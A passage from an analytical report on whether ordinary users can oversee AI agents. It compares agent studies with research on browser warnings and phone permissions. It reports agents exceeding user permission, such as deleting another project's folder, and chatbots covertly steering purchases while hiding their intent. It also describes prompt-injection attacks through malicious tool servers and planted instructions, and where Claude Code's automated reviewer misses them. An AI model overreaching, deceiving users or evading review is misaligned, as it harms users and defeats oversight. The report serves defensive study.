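The results suggest why advice to "be careful" achieves so little. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants said they often checked AI output, and about as many felt confident that they could spot problems. Neither answer predicted who would notice an attack. People who said they trusted the agent's output less during a task noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the others, but they may have trusted it less because they had noticed something wrong.

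### Whether technical experts do better

Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants at every warning level. With the one-time notice, experts detected 6.8% of attacks and other participants detected 9.6%. In the task with the malicious software package, experts detected no attacks, while others detected 8.1%. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts used their knowledge to judge the agent's work but assumed the agent itself was working properly.

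The explanation may be right, but the evidence for a paradox is weak. If the percentages are shares of tasks, the first comparison is between 14 of 207 and 33 of 342, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues report no significance test for it. They also gave the code and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts and non-experts did not face the same mix of attacks. It is safer to conclude that technical skill gave people no visible advantage in HAT-Lab.

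Programming skill did help in another experiment, in which people knew that the agent's work might be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden flaw. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the flaws, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes sense because a person has to understand code to find a flaw in it. Many programmers lack the knowledge needed to find a poisoned tool description.

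An informed supervisor, then, is someone who knows how the particular task can go wrong. An accountant may be better than a software engineer at supervising an agent that handles invoices.

### Warnings that increased trust

Many HAT-Lab participants who missed an attack trusted AI agents more afterwards, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the attack rated the pleasantness of the experience 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed it.

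Some of that extra trust may come from a session that seemed to go well, but the comments show that at least some people treated a warning as proof that the system was protecting them. This is a problem for AI companies' labels and reminders, because a user who has seen a warning and found nothing wrong may check less the next time. When Li and colleagues asked what protection people wanted, real-time warnings were the most popular choice (61.1%), followed by limits on what the agent could do by itself (54.1%).

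### Choosing tools from a directory

A user's first chance to notice a bad tool comes before they install it. Song and colleagues tested this with 20 people, most of them developers, researchers or students in software and AI. They built an imitation directory of 13 MCP servers (12 elsewhere in the paper), four of them malicious. They first asked participants to choose servers for a travel-planning agent, without mentioning any danger.

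Fifteen of the 20 participants chose at least one malicious server. Participants each picked about three of the 13 servers. Three picked at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time, so the participants' judgement gave them no protection. One participant explained that they paid more attention to what the servers did than to security.

The researchers then told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. One person found all four, and eight found none. Participants made 23 of a possible 80 correct identifications in total, slightly fewer than expected if each had named four servers at random, although some may have named fewer than four. Finally, the researchers told participants which servers were malicious and asked how each attack worked, and nobody explained all four correctly.

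This result is stronger evidence against the informed-user view than HAT-Lab's, because these participants knew there was something to find. Experience did help, as the six people with a security background found 13 of a possible 24, while the other 14 found 10 of 56. The two participants with no technical experience found none. Fourteen of the 20 participants relied mainly on reading the source code, which most office workers can't do. With so few participants, none of these figures is precise, but ordinary users would probably do worse than this group.

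People who can spot a malicious tool may not keep looking for one. The participant who found all four servers admitted that, in everyday use, they checked only the first few approval prompts and then approved everything by default.

At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances made them more trusting, but these can mislead. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three real directories, with documentation that openly described its simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". Sixteen of the 20 participants thought the directories should act as gatekeepers, which is much closer to the view that providers should be responsible.

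### Problems in plain view

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people do better when nothing is hidden from them. Each of 300 people in the US wrote a message for an everyday situation, such as answering their mother's question about work, and then compared it with an agent's version. The agent's message contained private details that didn't belong there, such as confidential plans from the user's company, and participants could read all of it before choosing between the two.

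Even so, 48.0% preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if they sent the agent's message only when they preferred it, and to 55.0% if they also sent it when they thought both were good. The participants decided afterwards which details were harmful, so they had missed leaks that they objected to once someone pointed them out.

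The researchers selected messages that leaked private information, some of them from older models, so the study doesn't show how often agents leak it. They also didn't mention privacy until people had made their choices, and someone who had learned to ask "does this person need to know this?" might have done better. But the result shows that showing users a draft is a weak safeguard when the draft reads well.

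A more detailed record of the agent's work may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent that lists its steps. In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One person ordering a pizza believed a log in which the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart held only two.

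For the third study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, the display also made them more confident that the agent was right. The studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they give reason not to assume that more transparency will make people better supervisors.

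Dissanayake and colleagues looked most closely at where checking fails. Their participants knew that the program's automatic tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden flaws. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more to check the agent's work than run the required tests, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check itself. But only 35 of those efforts produced evidence that could reveal the flaw, and in five of the 35 the person didn't recognise what it showed. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. With a travel budget or an expenses claim too, working out one case where the answer is obvious is much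 more useful than asking the agent whether its work is correct.

People improved with feedback, fixing 10 of 36 flaws in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the improvement is still the best sign in these studies that people can learn to supervise. But their alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

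### Noticing and resisting

An agent can also steer its user towards a product, one of the warning signs that people can understand without technical knowledge. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot told to promote those titles, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of its users noticed any steering. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intentions, 14.6% noticed.

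Even when people were told in advance and the sponsored books were labelled, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop. This seems to suggest that informing people does little to help them supervise a tool, but a reader may knowingly accept a promoted book that sounds good. The stakes were also much lower than in choosing a doctor or pension.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap between what people notice and what they do. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring certain brands. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but people did not flag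 significantly more replies. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect on what they followed, but the 150 participants were split into five groups, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

A warning can therefore protect people who never work out what is wrong, and studies that measure only whether people notice a problem, such as HAT-Lab, may underestimate the value of warnings. But the warnings in *AI Watchdog* came from a separate program that had to detect the manipulation first, so the user had help supervising.

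Watching an agent can also help without such a program. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that browse websites with manipulative designs, such as a sign-up form that makes consent to personalised advertising look compulsory. Agents often fell for these designs, and sometimes went along with them even after recognising them, because they prioritised finishing the task. When a person could watch and take over, the pair avoided more of the designs. But supervising the agent took mental effort and narrowed people's attention, so they still missed some of the manipulation.

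## What browser warnings and phone permissions taught about warning non-experts

Browser and phone makers have been asking ordinary people to judge danger for much longer than makers of AI agents have. They can also count how millions of people respond to real warnings on their own devices, which the experiments with agents could not do.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

When a web address begins with HTTPS, the browser encrypts its traffic with the site and checks the site's certificate, a digital document that confirms the browser has reached the right server. If the check fails, the browser shows a certificate warning, because someone on the network, such as the operator of a fake café hotspot, may be impersonating the site to read or change the traffic. Older studies call this an SSL warning, after an early name for the encryption.

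Browsers often show SSL warnings when there is no attacker. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings*, a set of slides from Chrome's security team, lists harmless causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, public wifi login pages, antivirus software and site owners' mistakes. The browser usually can't tell these cases from an attack, so it lets the user decide whether to continue.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, tested how well users make that decision. They surveyed 409 people online, then gave 100 people information to look up in a laboratory, where a certificate warning interrupted the task. Most people ignored it:

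| Browser | Ignored the warning on their bank's site | Ignored the warning on a library site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

People were only slightly more careful with their bank than with a library catalogue. Fewer than half of the survey respondents could explain a warning accurately in their own words. One said "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". Using a Mac might protect someone from a virus, but it doesn't stop an attacker from intercepting the connection. Firefox 3's warning did better than the others, but it took several steps to get past, and some participants found it so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

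Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers, told Good Morning America that people dismiss such messages because "nothing bad happened before and they think nothing bad will happen again." The team concluded that browsers should reduce or drop some warnings.

When another group repeated the experiment, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users ignored the warning on their bank's site. But more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. People probably ignore such warnings less often at home.

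### What people did on their own computers

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using statistics from people who had agreed to share them. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
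| Site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed five of the six warnings most of the time, much more often than the laboratory studies had suggested. The malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on Google's list of dangerous sites. The list is rarely wrong, and Akhawe and Felt treat its errors as negligible. Users therefore have good reason to trust these warnings, whereas certificate warnings are often false alarms.

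The two browsers handled certificate warnings differently, so the gap in their click-through rates doesn't show that Chrome users were more reckless. Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its faulty certificate. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass a fifth of its certificate warnings, including those on some sensitive sites such as PayPal, and the study excluded these. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

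Technical skill didn't make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. But Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings more often than Linux users did. Still, the overall pattern resembles the result in HAT-Lab, where technical experts had no visible advantage.

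Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which certificate warnings were caused by real attacks. Some people who clicked through may have correctly recognised a false alarm, so a high click-through rate shows that a warning isn't working well but doesn't measure how many people came to harm.

### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Chrome's old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and discussed certificates, security credentials and the computer's operating system. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and told users in one sentence that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. By a standard formula, the reading level fell from eleventh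 grade in US schools to between sixth and seventh.

The researchers tested this wording and that of other browsers in a survey with 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malicious software. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text and the 50% expected from random guessing.

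Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% chose bank statements, the same as with the old text. Most respondents thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. They were better at judging when to worry. With every wording, they rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site.

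The researchers then showed different warnings to people using test versions of Chrome and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site. Their new design highlighted the safe choice with a bright blue button and put the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", an approach they call opinionated design.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
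| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The clearer text raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the grey design raised it by another 26.2. When Google released that version to all users in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

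Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the warning more than they wanted them to obey it, and they say they failed to achieve that understanding. They also couldn't measure how many people missed the "Advanced" link and gave up, or opened the site in another browser. Still, many more people avoided possible attacks, without having to understand certificates. The result gives some support to user supervision, but it is better evidence that makers should be responsible for protecting users, because the improvement came almost entirely from a decision by the browser's designers.

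### Why Chrome removed the padlock

Besides warnings, browsers also showed a small padlock next to the web address when the connection was secure. The padlock, which dates from the 1990s, meant that nobody on the network could read or alter the traffic, but not that the site was honest. A criminal can encrypt the connection to a fake bank just as well as a real bank can encrypt its own.

According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research knew precisely what the browser padlock meant, although Google had redesigned it in 2016 to reduce confusion. When Google showed people an imaginary online shop, they looked at the padlock to decide whether the shop was trustworthy, even though nearly all phishing sites displayed one by then.

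In an eye-tracking study that Akhawe and Felt summarise, none of the 16 participants looked at the browser's padlock icon when asked to browse normally. The icon therefore did little for people who weren't thinking about security, and it falsely reassured some who were.

Google replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023. By then, more than 95% of the pages people opened in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, so the padlock gave users very little information about any particular site. Google kept the "Not Secure" label for unencrypted sites, so Chrome now marks the exception instead of the normal case.

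Connector directories could easily repeat this mistake with their badges, which Song and colleagues' participants also tended to trust. A directory could avoid some of the problem by stating what it checked, or by marking only the connectors that failed.

### How people get used to warnings

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated event habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, published in 2018, Vance and colleagues measured it with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Participants paid less attention to a warning each time they saw it, and their attention recovered only partly overnight. Their attention faded more slowly if the warning's appearance kept changing.

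The team also ran a three-week experiment with people installing apps on their phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings changed in appearance. This suggests that designers can hold people's attention for longer by varying how warnings look. But if nearly all the warnings are false alarms, varying their appearance mainly makes people spend more time on them.

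Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation in Chrome. The most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, caused 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. About half of the users who clicked through did so within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less common, and users clicked through 57.4% of them and took longer to decide. Akhawe and Felt think fatigue is a likely cause of this pattern, but they also take the difference between error types as a sign that some people read the message. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't separate them.

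People also ignore warnings for reasons other than habituation. In 2018 Reeder and colleagues published a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, who answered questions just after seeing a real warning. The users gave many reasons for their decisions, and no single cause, such as habituation, was dominant. This fits with an earlier finding by Felt and colleagues that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which leaves people little chance to get used to it.

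### Secure connections by default

According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), users may overlook Chrome's "Not Secure" label for unencrypted sites, and the label appears only after the browser has connected and exposed their data. It can't appear at all when an unencrypted page immediately redirects the user to another. In October 2026 Google therefore changed Chrome's default settings so that the browser tries to connect securely to every public site and, if it can't, asks the user for permission before connecting.

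Google could not have done this ten years earlier without showing people too many warnings. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of pages opened over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Even at that level, a warning for every unencrypted page would have interrupted about one page visit in 50, or about two a day for someone who opens 100 pages daily.

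Google made the warnings rarer in several ways. Once a user allows a site, Chrome doesn't warn about it again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. Chrome also doesn't warn about the settings pages of home routers and similar devices. These devices can't easily get certificates, and an attacker could tamper with the pages only from the same local network. The Chrome team also asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic to fix their sites. Google introduced the setting as an option in 2022, tested it as a default on a small share of users, and turned it on in April 2026 for more than a billion people who had chosen extra protection. In early data from the full release, nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more.

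These figures measure annoyance, but they don't show how many people turn back when they see the new warning or how many attacks it prevents.

Some site owners object to the change. Scripting News (2026), a blog with posts from the early web, complains that Chrome now puts a warning in front of a harmless piece from 2000. The blogger accepts that the wording is strictly true but thinks it makes the site itself look dangerous. Google can justify the warning, because an attacker on the network can alter an old page as easily as a new one. The complaint about the wording is harder to dismiss, since Felt and colleagues found that people struggle to identify the source of the danger.

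Google is also matching the strength of a warning to its confidence that a site is harmful. Finance.ua's *Chrome попереджатиме про підозрілі сайти ще до їх відкриття* describes two levels for people who use Chrome's Enhanced Protection. If a site looks suspicious but Chrome isn't sure, the user sees a small window and can go back or mark the site as safe. The full red page appears only if the site is very likely to be harmful. This should help preserve the red page's credibility, provided people don't start to treat the smaller window as a formality.

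Keeping warnings rare takes continuing work by people other than users. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 2026) that from 15 March 2027 it would stop trusting certificates that depend on one older type of key. Sites that haven't replaced theirs by then will trigger a full-page warning. If many owners miss the deadline, their visitors will see a serious warning even though nobody is attacking them.

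### Phone permissions

Before installing an app, users of early Android versions saw a list of permissions, which could include access to contacts, location and text messages. They had to accept the whole list or give up the app. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues, tested whether people used this list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory.

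In both studies, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. A minority noticed the list and understood it reasonably well, but the system depended on nearly everyone doing so.

The list also appeared after people had chosen the app and wanted to use it, but before they could know why a torch app or a game needed their location. In Android 6, released in 2015, Google moved requests for the most sensitive permissions to the moment when the app first needed them. A user who taps the microphone button in a messaging app can see why it asks to record sound. Users could also refuse one permission and keep the app, or withdraw a permission later.

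Asking users the first time an app uses a permission solves only part of the problem, because the app can later use the same permission for something else. In 2015 Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people phones that recorded each time an app used protected data, then asked them about some of those occasions. At least 80% of participants would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. But apps use protected data so often that asking every time would make a phone unusable.

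Google's later changes mostly limited how much access an app got when a user approved a single request. Since Android 10, users have been able to share their location with an app only while they are using it. Android 11, released in 2020, added one-time permissions for location, camera and microphone. It also began automatically removing permissions from apps that had not been opened for several months, a feature Google later extended to older versions of Android. In Android 13, a photo picker lets users give an app access to only the pictures they choose.

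The photo picker is the best of these changes because users have no security question to answer. They choose a picture as part of the task, and the app can access only that picture.

Sign-in pages for connectors still ask for broad permissions before the user has started a task, as Android did before 2015. An AI company could borrow from later versions of Android by giving a connector access for only one chat, or by disconnecting it after three months without use, so that users wouldn't have to remember to review their connectors. A file picker could likewise give an agent only the documents it needs instead of the user's whole Drive.

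### Applying these lessons to agents

The first lesson is to warn rarely. Chrome's designers looked for ways to make each warning unnecessary, and the makers of agents could do the same. If a user asks for a summary of Friday's meetings, the agent has little reason to ask whether it may read Friday's calendar. Users also learn from such prompts that prompts don't matter, and approval fatigue makes this worse for people who use agents all day.

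When a warning is necessary, it should be specific and give the details in its main text. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and that nobody in their Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Few people are therefore likely to open the "Learn more" links beside OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels.

Warnings about an agent's actions may be easier to write clearly than browser warnings. Felt and colleagues struggled to make a warning brief, simple and specific at once because an intercepted connection is an abstract danger. Most office workers can understand "Send your March payslip to an address you have never written to?" without training. A prompt such as "Allow Gmail to send a message?" leaves out what is being sent and to whom, which they need to know.

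The safe choice should also be the easy one. In a browser, that means a prominent button for going back. An agent could offer to save an email as a draft or move files to a folder instead of deleting them, so that a cautious user doesn't lose the work. Making the risky choice slower is less reliable, because another click rarely changes the minds of people who have decided to go on. Felt and colleagues report that extra steps raised adherence to warnings by 2 to 15% in earlier studies, but Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of Firefox users who had taken the first two steps past a certificate warning also took the third.

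Where possible, software makers should remove the decision from the user. Chrome does this when it blocks an impersonated site and gives no option to continue. In Enhanced Protection mode, it also clears the clipboard when it detects a dangerous command that a scam site has persuaded someone to copy. An AI provider that knows an MCP server is malicious should block it, because some people would click through a warning.

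### Where the comparison breaks down

A browser can often identify a danger before the user sees anything, by comparing an address with a list of known phishing sites or finding that a certificate has expired. An agent's harmful action may have the same form as a harmless one. Sending a file to an accountant and sending it to a thief both take one call to the same tool, and the accountant may have a new email address. The agent's maker can warn the user that the address is new, but can't be sure whether it belongs to the accountant or a thief.

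This also changes what counts as a good result. When a browser displays a phishing warning, leaving is almost always right, so designers can push everyone to leave and count each person who does as a success. But users want most of the actions an agent proposes, so a design that pushed them to refuse would mostly stop useful work, and a high refusal rate would be a sign of failure. If an agent asks before sending each of 20 emails a day, and one email in 5,000 is harmful, the user would see a harmful one about every 250 days, after approving thousands of good ones.

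Remembering a user's answer is also less useful for agents than for browsers. If someone allows Chrome to open an old unencrypted site, the permission applies to that site, and the risk is much the same next week. But an agent allowed to send email may write to a different recipient with different contents each time. Remembering the answer removes prompts for harmful messages as well as harmless ones. A narrower permission, such as "replies to this customer", would be safer to remember, though the agent could still attach the wrong file.

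The web also became safer because site owners could adopt HTTPS and browsers could check automatically whether they had. This is hard to copy for agents because no certificate can confirm that an action is what the user meant.

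## Whether approving each action protects AI users

User supervision depends on people refusing harmful requests and allowing useful ones, even after many prompts in a row. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people do this in programming and everyday tasks.

### How people answer approval prompts

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of its prompts. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what an agent proposes is reasonable. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions.

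Many users have also turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

Answering many permission prompts can make people less attentive to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. When Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handled permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. These answers may understate the problem,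 because Dissanayake and colleagues found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users are often unaware of their own lapses.

Prompts can also fail because they give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and lists problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reports of damage can't show how often prompts prevented it, but in those 31 cases even a more alert user might not have found the information they needed in the prompt.

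### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic tested human approval before it changed Claude Code's default settings. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated review.

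Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and automated review blocked 89%. The published figures also reveal how often the two agreed:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past automated review (about 5%), although supporters of user supervision hope that people will catch what filters miss. The testers did better with the commands that automated review also blocked, catching 137 of 937 (about 15%). Adding a person to the automated review would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked from 89% to 89.6%.

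Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue and resembles how people get used to browser warnings. But some of the drop could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the planted command at random, and testers who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

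The sample is large enough that chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points, but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic published the result to justify a product change it wanted to make anyway. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so it is unclear how well those who refused the dangerous command could tell it from harmless ones.

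Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

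### What automated review does and misses

Anthropic's auto mode lets low-risk actions, such as reading a file, run immediately. It sends riskier ones to a separate reviewing model, which decides quickly and reasons for longer only if something looks wrong. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read, so neither the agent nor a planted instruction can persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

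Automated review did worse in Anthropic's March tests than in its August experiment. The system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but it missed about nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for this one. A similar mistake in an office would be to treat "tidy up my inbox" as consent to delete mail permanently.

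The August commands were clearly dangerous, but the March cases are harder to judge because they were actions an agent had tried while attempting to help. Some of the 52 came from sessions where an employee had denied the action, so an attentive person can catch things the reviewer misses, even if the August testers seldom did. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high, and in August it still advised people to check major changes to live systems themselves.

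Anthropic has improved the reviewer since March. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he doubts that it could stop a malicious software package whose instructions make theft look like a normal step in setting up a test.

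A reviewer that looks for dangerous actions can miss actions that are only outside what the user agreed to. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 points where an agent exceeded the user's earlier permission. Auto mode stopped six of them. In one case it let the agent delete a folder belonging to a different project, because deleting a local file is not suspicious in itself. The researchers built a rival system to detect such oversteps, so the comparison favours their product, and many of the 291 were probably harmless. They also say that auto mode was never designed for this job. Still, an office worker whose agent cancels the wrong meeting has much the same problem, because cancelling a meeting is not suspicious either.

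Auto mode now reaches more people than it did in March, when it was a preview for some programmers. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in late October began doing the same for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says its August data are specifically about Claude Code, so the finding that automated review works better than human approval comes from programming and may not hold for someone whose agent handles mail, calendars and shopping.

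### Approving everything, filtered prompts and standing rules

Yan's simulated day of errands is closer to that kind of use. In it, 113 non-experts supervised 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, such as booking an airport ride, and the other seven were overreach. Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. Another saw only the prompts that a model passed on. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

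| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Prompts filtered by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by users | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

In the filtered design, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, so the 53.9% came entirely from users' refusals. Users in this design saw eight fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they were no better at refusing overreach. In a session of about 11 minutes, fatigue was probably not the main reason for bad approvals.

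User-written rules did worst mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw, or two thirds. Only 15 overreach actions went ahead because of an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, as intended, but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

People who had written rules approved more of the same requests than people who had not. The difference remains large even after allowing for the most cautious participants, who may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompts. Of the 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about announcing their trip publicly, 15 approved the post. If the other four members of the group had all refused, the approval rate would still have been 43%, about twice the 21% among people asked to approve every action. Perhaps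 writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, much as some HAT-Lab participants took a warning as reassurance. Yan's data can't show whether this is so, but participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

Participants' stated preferences were a poor guide to what they approved. Before the task, they said whether they would want an assistant to do various things automatically, after asking, or never. In the group that wrote rules, participants saw 56 prompts to approve overreach of a kind they had said they never wanted, and they approved 24.

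Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but then recruited extra people only for the rules group, which had ended up small, and this complicates the results. Among the 94 participants from the random stage, the rules group still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve each action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be about 10 to 40 points.

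A bigger problem is that Yan labelled anything the day's tasks didn't call for as "overreach", though people may welcome an offer they didn't ask for. Among those who approved every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Excluding the airport call, that group blocked about 68% of the overreach. It is also hard to call someone careless for buying $12 travel insurance when the prompt stated the purchase and its price. The experiment measures how well each design kept the agent to its assigned tasks, which only partly overlaps with protecting users from harm.

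### Why the blocking rates differ so much

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when asked to approve each action, while Anthropic's testers blocked under 14% of dangerous commands. The difference probably comes from how often bad requests came up and how easy they were to recognise, not from people being better at refusing a lounge pass than a command that could wreck a computer.

A third experiment helps separate the two. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so an ordinary approval prompt doesn't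 reveal the problem.

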